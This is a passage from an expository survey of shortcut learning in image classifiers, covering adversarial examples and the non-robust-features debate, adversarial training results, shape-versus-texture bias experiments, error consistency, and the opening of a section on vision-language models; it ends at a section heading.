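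In a neural network, the most harmful direction changes as the image changes, so one large step is not enough. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has gone past the limit, the method moves it back to the limit. The search can get stuck, so its failure to find an error does not prove that none exists.

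### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit something a network learned from its data, rather than being mere flaws in the network. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $g$ useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ is positive, so the feature tends to point to the right class. A useful feature is non-robust if the permitted changes to the image can make that average negative.

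Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. They made two versions of the set, one with targets chosen at random and one with targets set by a fixed rule, under which every cat, for instance, might be labelled "deer". The altered cats still look like cats to a person, so the labels appear wrong. Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet.

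| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence of what the network learned. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have called an ordinary cat a deer and scored close to zero. Only the faint alterations linked the training images to their new labels in a way that could help on ordinary photographs. The network must therefore have learned patterns in those alterations, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of deer. These patterns predict the class although people do not notice them, and a rule based on them fits the definition of a shortcut. They also explain why an adversarial example made for one network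 often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

The experiment is weaker evidence that networks prefer these patterns to visible ones. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed relabelling with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The new network gave the right label for 23.7% of ordinary photographs, but for 40.4% it gave the label that the fixed rule would assign to the visible object. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3% respectively.

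Visible cues may also have helped in the random version. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its link with the labels, but nudging each image towards its new label restores a little of it. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) traced at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such leaks. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the fixed version guards against this, because its visible cues point to the wrong label and small changes cannot reverse them.

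*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the effect occurs even with unaltered images. A network trained only on photographs that another model had misclassified, labeled with that model's wrong answers, still did well on the original test. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a visible shortcut. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that mistake can learn the same association and then recognize some real frogs by their backgrounds. Learning from apparently wrong labels therefore does not by itself show that the useful cue is invisible.

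Some researchers doubt that the faint patterns carry much information about the objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave images containing only such patterns to four training methods, three of which learn without labels. On CIFAR-10, the method most affected reached only 31% of the accuracy it achieved with ordinary images. With images built from the features of a network trained to resist pixel changes, the lowest share was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns are more like shortcuts for one method of training. They had extracted the patterns from networks trained with labels, which favours the method that uses labels, but the other images also came from such networks and remained useful for all four methods.

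People may be able to recognize some of what fools a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images.

### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

Nakkiran also found adversarial examples that seem to be plain flaws. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different random starts, kept giving the right answer. With the $\ell_\infty$ limit, these changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For changes found by an ordinary search, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the new examples, the resulting network gave the right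 label for 2.5% of ordinary photographs. It had learned the visible objects with their shifted labels, so the alterations contained little useful information.

He also built a dataset with no faint cue to learn. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses only brightness solves this task and withstands pixel changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a network trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network. Memorizing wrong labels can therefore make a network fragile even when the data contain only an obvious cue.

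Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. The remaining disagreement is about what share do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated this share for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They showed each successful adversarial example to four copies of the network trained from other random starts. They counted the example as a flaw if it changed the copies' combined answer by less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes.

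| Largest permitted change per pixel | Share of successful examples counted as flaws |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

An ordinary search at the limit most often used for CIFAR-10 therefore almost always finds changes that also affect other networks. The estimate assumes that copies of a network learn the same useful patterns, because changes to a useful pattern that only one copy had learned would count as flaws. A second check still supports the distinction. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network correctly classified about 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, compared with 4.5% of those from an ordinary search.

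Faint patterns in ordinary photographs may cause errors even when no one has searched for images that a model gets wrong. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist pixel changes. On 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs (4.3%), only the resistant network was right. Removing fine detail from these photographs let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. But the ordinary network had got all of these photographs wrong, so almost any alteration would correct some of them. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of the group and a similar number into it. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because misleading patterns disappear from some images and emerge in others, but the same turnover would occur if the network's classifications were borderline.

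### Searching over poses and patches

A search can also vary properties that people can name. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used rendering software to vary the six numbers that set an object's position and rotation. They placed 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background so that the surroundings could not affect the model's answer. Inception-v3 recognized 83.2% of the renderings from usual viewpoints. In random poses, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to cause an error.

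The random poses include upside-down buses and objects so distant that they are tiny, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so the 3.09% accuracy can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail on a road. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. However, if ResNet-50 failed on about 97% of all random poses, it would share about 97% of Inception-v3's errors even if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of images, is more informative because it failed on only 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

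These errors suggest that the network had learned how buses look from the usual angles. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as the pattern of windows along one side, or it may have lacked the ability to recognize buses from unfamiliar angles. Alcorn and colleagues added the misleading poses to the training images, but this did not help much with other objects of the same classes. A test to distinguish the two explanations would need to change the windows while keeping the pose fixed.

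Researchers also search for visible patches that cause errors when placed on or near an object. Such patches have made detectors miss people or misread traffic signs. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a printed patch has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, so designers usually optimize it over many simulated views. It argues that patch testing has lagged behind patch design, and proposes testing one fixed patch under controlled changes of view in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences on a large set of patch images, but leaves patches printed on clothes or cars to future work.

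A patch that fools a detector shows that a small area can affect the detector's output more than the rest of the picture does. It is poor evidence about ordinary shortcuts because people don't come across such patterns by accident. The carton watermark was different because the training photographs contained the same kind of mark.

A failure found by search proves that the model makes at least one error within the permitted changes. It does not show how common such errors are in use, because the search selects changes that cause them. Estimating their frequency would require a sample of the conditions in which the model's images are taken. Frequency matters less for security, because an attacker can run the same search.

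An image that a model gets wrong identifies a shortcut only if people can interpret what changed. If replacing grass with sand changes the model's answer from "cow" to "horse", the model was probably using the ground as a cue. A pixel search makes thousands of tiny changes to the cow and the grass together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Restricting the search to the grass would show that those pixels can influence the answer, but the model might respond to specially designed noise there without normally using grass as a cue.

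### Training against the search

Adversarial training includes the search in the training process. For each batch of images, the program looks for harmful changes and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the changed images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Crawford and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.7% after a search with a limit of 8/255. Adversarial training changed these figures to 87.8% and 61.6%. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to get robustness from the data alone, by rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features a robust network uses. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network,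 but only 2.0% at 8/255.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares robust classifiers using AutoAttack, a standard set of searches. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or extra optimization while classifying, because searches adapted to such defences often defeat them. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better search could find more errors.

Much of the recent progress comes from adding images made by diffusion models to the training set. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also add a loss term that encourages the classifier, while it trains on altered images, to form internal representations similar to those of a diffusion model. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

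| Training | Generated images | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, convolutional network | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial, convolutional network | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial, convolutional network | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| The same, with the diffusion model as teacher | 50 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |

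The first four rows also differ in network size, design or length of training, so the number of generated images does not explain the whole improvement. The last two rows are a fair comparison, and the teacher adds less than a point to each score. The teacher helped more on ImageNet, where the limit on pixel changes was 4/255. A convolutional network's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.3% on unaltered photographs and from 54.3% to 56.4% under AutoAttack. Robust networks can now match ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but they still misclassify more than a quarter of those images after small pixel changes.

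### Robust networks that rely on backgrounds

A network can resist pixel changes and still use the background as a shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with $\ell_2$ limits and half with $\ell_\infty$ limits. On ImageNet-9, the test with pasted backgrounds, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger background gap than ordinary networks of the same kind. One network's gap was 18.9% of its accuracy on same-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts.

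The evidence is much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ training. Only five of those ten networks had a larger gap on ImageNet-9, and only six did on Waterbirds, about as many as expected by chance.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model. The most harmful change increases the size of the model's error by $\varepsilon$ times a measure of its weights. This measure is the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an $\ell_2$ limit, and the sum of their absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Suppose the animal and the ground give a model the same number. The model then produces the same output with a weight of 1 on the animal or ½ on each. With an $\ell_2$ limit, using both reduces the measure from 1 to $\sqrt{1/4+1/4} \approx 0.71$, so training favours adding the ground. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the measure is 1 either way. But if the ground's number is three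 times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the ground alone gives the same output and reduces the measure to ⅓, so $\ell_\infty$ training also favours the ground.

Wang and colleagues found in theory and in artificial data that $\ell_\infty$ changes to the training examples can also reduce reliance on a shortcut when the shortcut's link with the label is moderately strong. When the link was very strong, this still happened if the intended cue was easy to separate. They did not test photographs.

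A shortcut can improve a model's score on an adversarial test. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most images in five of the classes were slightly red and most in the other five were slightly green. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint gave the networks a second cue to use when the attack disrupted the object, so their higher accuracy was partly due to the shortcut.

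## How people and models use shape and texture

Researchers have debated since 2018 whether image classifiers recognize objects mainly by shape or by surface texture. In one test, a standard ResNet-50 relied on texture almost four times out of five. In another, it kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and lost most of it when the shapes were broken up. The two tests measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

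### A cat with an elephant's skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so recognizing the cat doesn't reveal whether shape or texture was used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture using the local patterns of another. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. The elephant textures showed skin, but the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side because a bottle has no distinctive surface. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

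They then made 1,280 combined images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, which leaves 1,200 conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a flash of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer, and their instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

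Shape bias is the share of answers that follow shape, counting only answers that name either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

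The formula leaves out answers that name neither category, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. This can make the score misleading. Suppose a network names the shape in 20 of 100 conflict images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If retraining cuts the texture answers to 5 and the network now names neither in 75 images, its shape bias rises to 80%, although it still names the shape in only 20 images.

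Geirhos and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each photograph redone in the style of a random painting, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the bias comes from the training images at least as much as from the network's design. Networks can do well on ordinary ImageNet without learning much more than texture. A network that could see only 9 × 9 pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. For a network of the same kind trained and tested on the stylized images, the figure was only 10.0%.

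The paper's results on ImageNet-C give mixed support to its claim that shape makes networks robust to damaged images. The ResNet-50 with the lower error described earlier was trained on both photographs and painted versions. The network with the 81% shape bias was trained on painted versions alone, and its mean corruption error was 77.3%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, so a strong preference for shape was evidently not enough to produce robustness. The shape-biased network did better than the ordinary one on noise but worse on most kinds of blur.

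### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the experiment's design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. One of their objections is that style transfer carries over colour and small shapes along with texture, so the images mix cues, as in the bottle and clock textures. A network that answers "clock" for an aeroplane covered in clock texture may have recognized small clock faces, which is arguably a use of shape.

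Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. In the availability experiments described earlier, a ResNet-18 relied more on whichever cue covered more pixels, so this difference in area is a plausible source of bias. A control experiment in the 2018 paper supports the objection. When object silhouettes were filled with texture and the background was left white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, while people still mostly chose the shape. Geirhos and colleagues warn that shape and texture are harder to tell apart in these images than in the style-transfer ones.

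In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) also filled silhouettes with the texture of other objects. They found that shape played some role when a network classified artefacts, but little or none when it classified animals. Texture spread over the background therefore cannot fully explain why the networks used shape poorly.

The third objection is that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged the human participants to match shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had asked ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. Uncertainty about which cue to report cannot explain that result. But these participants used the same icons, so the control does not rule out an effect of the icons.

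### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for what they call global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people also took the test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

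The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
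| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three quarters when the images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Training also made a large difference, as the same design kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images after a modern training recipe. Modern recipes heavily alter the training images, for example by blanking out patches, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have prepared some networks for the shuffled images.

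### Do these changes isolate the cues?

The comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair because the shuffling removed more shape than the filter removed texture. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by fine detail and local contrast, and shape by how well edges matched the original photograph. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A Gaussian blur removed more texture than the bilateral filter, leaving 35%, but it also reduced shape to 66%.

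Shuffling also adds hard seams between the pieces. The texture measure cannot detect these seams because its formula caps every score at 1, and shuffled images score exactly 1.000. The researchers mention the blocky edges as a limitation. Drawing a grid of similar edges over an intact photograph would show how much the seams alone reduce accuracy.

The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide on the coarse grid and 37 on the fine one. An eye or a wheel rim may fit inside a 37-pixel piece and survive the shuffling. The fall from 83% to 28% therefore suggests that the standard ResNet-50 depends on how parts fit together over very roughly 40 to 75 pixels. "Local shape" in this sense is far larger than fine texture but smaller than most whole objects in these pictures.

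This is good evidence that the network doesn't use only texture. A rule based on the statistics of fur or feathers should still largely work after shuffling, apart from disruption where the pieces meet. In a separate analysis of ImageNet, the classes still recognized unusually well after shuffling included corn, zebra and stone wall, which have patterns that look much the same wherever the pieces go. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to 33 × 33 pixel pieces had the right label among its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. A network can therefore score well without using arrangements over longer distances, but the standard ResNet-50 does use them.

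The 80% figure is higher than it would be on ImageNet as a whole, because most of the 800 photographs were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence and the 16 categories are broad. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing the texture left an average of 62% of the accuracy, and shuffling the pieces left 24%. Texture matters more when a network has to tell similar breeds apart. Still, 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

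The scoring also widened the gap between people and networks. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, while people only had to click on the right word. When they used each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score on the finely shuffled pictures rose from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human figure.

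The suppression test avoids the silhouette icons and the spread of texture into the background, but it does not isolate the cues cleanly either. It gives stronger evidence that networks depend on shape than that they depend little on texture.

### Two pictures made of the same pieces

Another approach keeps the texture constant and tests whether a model can use the arrangement of the parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another object, such as an elephant, in a different order. At each step of generation, the program estimates the noise in the picture twice, once for each arrangement and its prompt. It then puts the second estimate back into the original order and combines it with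 the first, so that the pieces gradually fit both objects.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ their labels. There are nine categories, so random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A rule that considers only the 16 pieces and ignores their order would score zero, because it gives both pictures the same answer. Reducing a model's use of texture does not raise the score unless the model also recognizes more of the objects.

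Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and the best came close to the human score. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scored 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. One version of DINOv2, which was trained without labels, scored 61.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 72 pairs, which would give each score a standard error of about 5 or 6 points. The large differences are therefore reliable, but the scores would not reliably rank models that are only a few points apart.

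Even the labelled-image transformer made some use of arrangement. A model that recognized each picture independently 49% of the time would get both right in about 24% of pairs, and guessing would name only 11% of single pictures correctly. Unfamiliar style could also lower a model's score, because the test pictures are generated paintings on a grey background, and models trained on large, varied web collections have probably seen more paintings. Testing models on paintings made in the same style from a single prompt, with no second object to accommodate, would help separate the effect of style from difficulty with arrangement.

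In a more direct test of DINOv2, Doshi and colleagues restricted which parts of the image could exchange information inside the network. When each part could draw only on its close neighbours, the score fell sharply, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. Blocking information from close neighbours instead made little difference. DINOv2 therefore needs information from distant parts of the image to recognize these objects.

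The Configural Shape Score and shape bias were only moderately correlated across models ($r = 0.64$). Training on painted images and training against adversarial changes both raised shape bias considerably but raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. This pattern is consistent with those methods mostly making networks less likely to classify images by texture.

### Texture on rendered objects

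Besides texture, filling a flat silhouette removes shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, both of which help to show the object's shape. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, kept these cues by starting from 3D models. They rendered 100 objects from ten categories at 12 angles and gave each view 100 different textures, producing 120,000 shaded images. They also made a flat version of each image. The background was always black, so the texture covered only the object.

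The study tested a ViT, a Swin transformer and three differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The 125 human participants were told to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another, and they answered by pressing keys.

| | Flat, named by shape | Flat, named by texture | Shaded, named by shape | Shaded, named by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five networks | 35% | 27% | 46% | 19% |
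| People, told which to name | 87% | 56% | 92% | about 58% |

The human figures show that people are much better than the networks at recognizing these shapes, but they do not measure shape bias because people and networks did different tasks. Even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would reach only about 61% on the flat images. People also did far better with shape than with texture when no icons were on the screen, so the icons probably do not account for most of people's preference for shape in the 2018 experiment.

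The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat images and 69% on the shaded ones, compared with 22% on the style-transfer images. The categories and pictures differ in several ways, so this gap can't be attributed entirely to texture spreading into the background. But a network's measured shape bias clearly depends on the images as well as the network. Training on painted images as well as photographs changed ResNet-50's bias by only two or three points here, much less than the rise from 22% to 81% in 2018, though the earlier network had trained on painted images alone.

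Cutler and colleagues also compared familiar views, such as an elephant from the side, with unfamiliar ones, such as an elephant from behind. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on unfamiliar views but left it at 95% on familiar ones. It raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points on familiar views and 8 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers infer that people use shading to work out an object's 3D form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. This is plausible, but people's accuracy on familiar views had little room to improve. Flat pictures that are harder to recognize from familiar angles would make the comparison fairer.

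Cutler and colleagues retrained only the ViT's last layer to name shapes, to find out whether the network lacked information about shape or gave it too little weight. Its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to between 95% and 98%, depending on which views they used for training, so the earlier layers must already have carried information that distinguished the shapes. However, the test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so the new layer may have learned to recognize those particular objects. Some of the gain may also come from practice with rendered pictures. Testing the network on new objects from the same categories would show how much it had learned about the shapes of those categories in general.

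### Recognizing silhouettes

A broader comparison by Kato, He and colleagues in the journal *iScience* covered more than 200 networks of many designs. According to the Swiss newspaper report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others filled the picture with many small copies of the object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results, and all did worse than people on the silhouettes.

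The number of networks makes it unlikely that the gap is a quirk of a few old designs, but its cause is less certain. Geirhos and colleagues had pointed out that their own silhouettes, black shapes on a white background, were also a distribution shift for networks trained on photographs, which is partly why they turned to conflict images. A network that does poorly on silhouettes without further training may take in too little about outlines, or it may have no practice with such pictures. Retraining only the last layer on silhouettes of some objects and testing on silhouettes of others would help to distinguish these explanations.

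### Bias, reliance and competence

The tests disagree largely because they measure three different quantities. Bias is which cue a model follows when two cues conflict. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses when a cue is missing. Competence is how well the model can do a task using one cue alone.

A hypothetical model shows how much shape bias can differ from the ability to recognize shapes. The model adds up points for each category and picks the one with the most, provided it has at least 2. An animal's shape adds 3 points and its texture adds 4. The model therefore classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, by 4 points to 3, and follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. Yet it can identify an animal from either cue alone, because each gives more than the minimum 2 points. Raising the points for shape from 3 to 5 would change its shape bias from 0%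 to 100% without making it any better at recognizing shapes.

Real networks are less clear-cut, but the same distinction explains most of the dispute. The figures below are for ResNet-50s with standard ImageNet training.

| Test | Quantity | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-transfer images | Bias: share of answers following shape | 22% | 96% |
| Flat textured silhouettes | Bias: share of answers following shape | 56% | Not measured |
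| Shaded textured objects | Bias: share of answers following shape | 69% | Not measured |
| Texture smoothed | Reliance on texture: accuracy kept | 80% | 98% |
| Small pieces shuffled | Reliance on local shape: accuracy kept | 28% | 76% |

A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need shape in ordinary photographs, so the measurements by Geirhos and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues can both be right. The titles of their papers contradict each other because each group defines "bias" as the quantity it measured. Both sets of results support the narrower claim that the standard ResNet-50 is more affected by texture than people are, but neither shows that it ignores shape.

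Competence measures what a model is able to do, which the other two quantities can miss. With its last layer retrained, the ViT could name the shapes far more often than its first answers suggested, so many of its original errors were not simply failures of capability. On the visual anagrams, by contrast, models with a higher shape bias after special training were hardly better at using the arrangement of parts. A tester who finds a texture shortcut therefore still has to check whether the model could do the task by shape. If it could, reweighting what it has already learned may be enough; otherwise, it has to learn something new.

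### Which images do people and models both miss?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and get different images wrong. Error consistency measures whether they miss the same ones more often than their accuracies alone would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa. If the observers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

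and, with $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person and a model each misclassify 20 of 100 images, their chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

| Images that both miss | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
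| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Both observers have 80% accuracy in every row. Similar average scores, such as CLIP's 75.8% and people's 76.3% on the finely shuffled pictures, therefore do not show that models and people process the pictures alike. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier research in which even robust models made different errors from people. On the distorted photographs of LAION-C, people and models also got largely different images wrong.

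Kappa cannot reach 1 when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If the person is right on 80% of the images and the model on 60%, the highest possible value is 0.55, even if the model misses every image the person misses. People also disagree with one another, so the fair comparison for a model's kappa is the kappa between two people, rather than 1. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it an elephant, this counts as agreement, although the different answers suggest that they used different cues.

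A high kappa does not prove that two observers use the same cue. Some pictures are hard for everyone because the object is tiny or hidden. A person who relies on shape and a model that relies on texture will both miss those, which will make their kappa positive. Conflict images are more informative because shape and texture lead to different answers on pictures that are otherwise easy to see.

### Should a model make human mistakes?

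A network's errors help show whether it is a good model of human vision. If it names the same objects as people but fails on different pictures, it is probably doing something the brain does not do. This concern partly motivated the 2018 experiment, because neuroscientists were already using such networks to predict activity in the brain's visual areas.

However, a model should not have to make human-like errors to count as understanding a scene. Some human mistakes come from the limits of the test, such as seeing a picture for a fifth of a second, and avoiding them does not mean a model understands the picture any less. Targeted training can also produce matching errors. After Cutler and colleagues retrained the ViT's last layer on familiar views, its results on flat and shaded images resembled the human pattern more closely. They note that people need no such training, and that networks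 trained to resemble people on one visual task often do not resemble them on others.

A preference for shape is not always correct. Telling a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier requires attention to the coat, and Cutler and colleagues note that people also use texture more for such fine distinctions. In satellite images, fields and residential areas differ more in pattern than in outline, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on such images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Under the working definition used here, the answer should follow the part of the image that the question is about. The people who saw a cat with elephant skin were told that no answer was wrong. A tester can count "elephant" as a mistake only if the question is clearly about the animal's form rather than its skin.

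## Vision-language models on altered and missing images

A VLM has more ways to reach an answer than an image classifier, because it also reads a question and has learned from a great deal of text. If asked how many legs a cow in a picture has, it can count them, recall that cows have four, or pick up a hint from the wording of the question. On an ordinary photograph, all three usually lead to "four".

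The wording of a prompt alone can affect a model's accuracy. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, researchers at Princeton University tested Qwen3-VL 32B, a VLM with 32 billion parameters, on pictures of animals, many with an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy fell from 33.0% to 28.9% when a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" came before the question.

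Researchers separate these sources in two main ways. They alter the image so that the prior gives the wrong answer, for instance by adding a fifth leg to the cow, or they leave out the image and count how many questions the model still gets right.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

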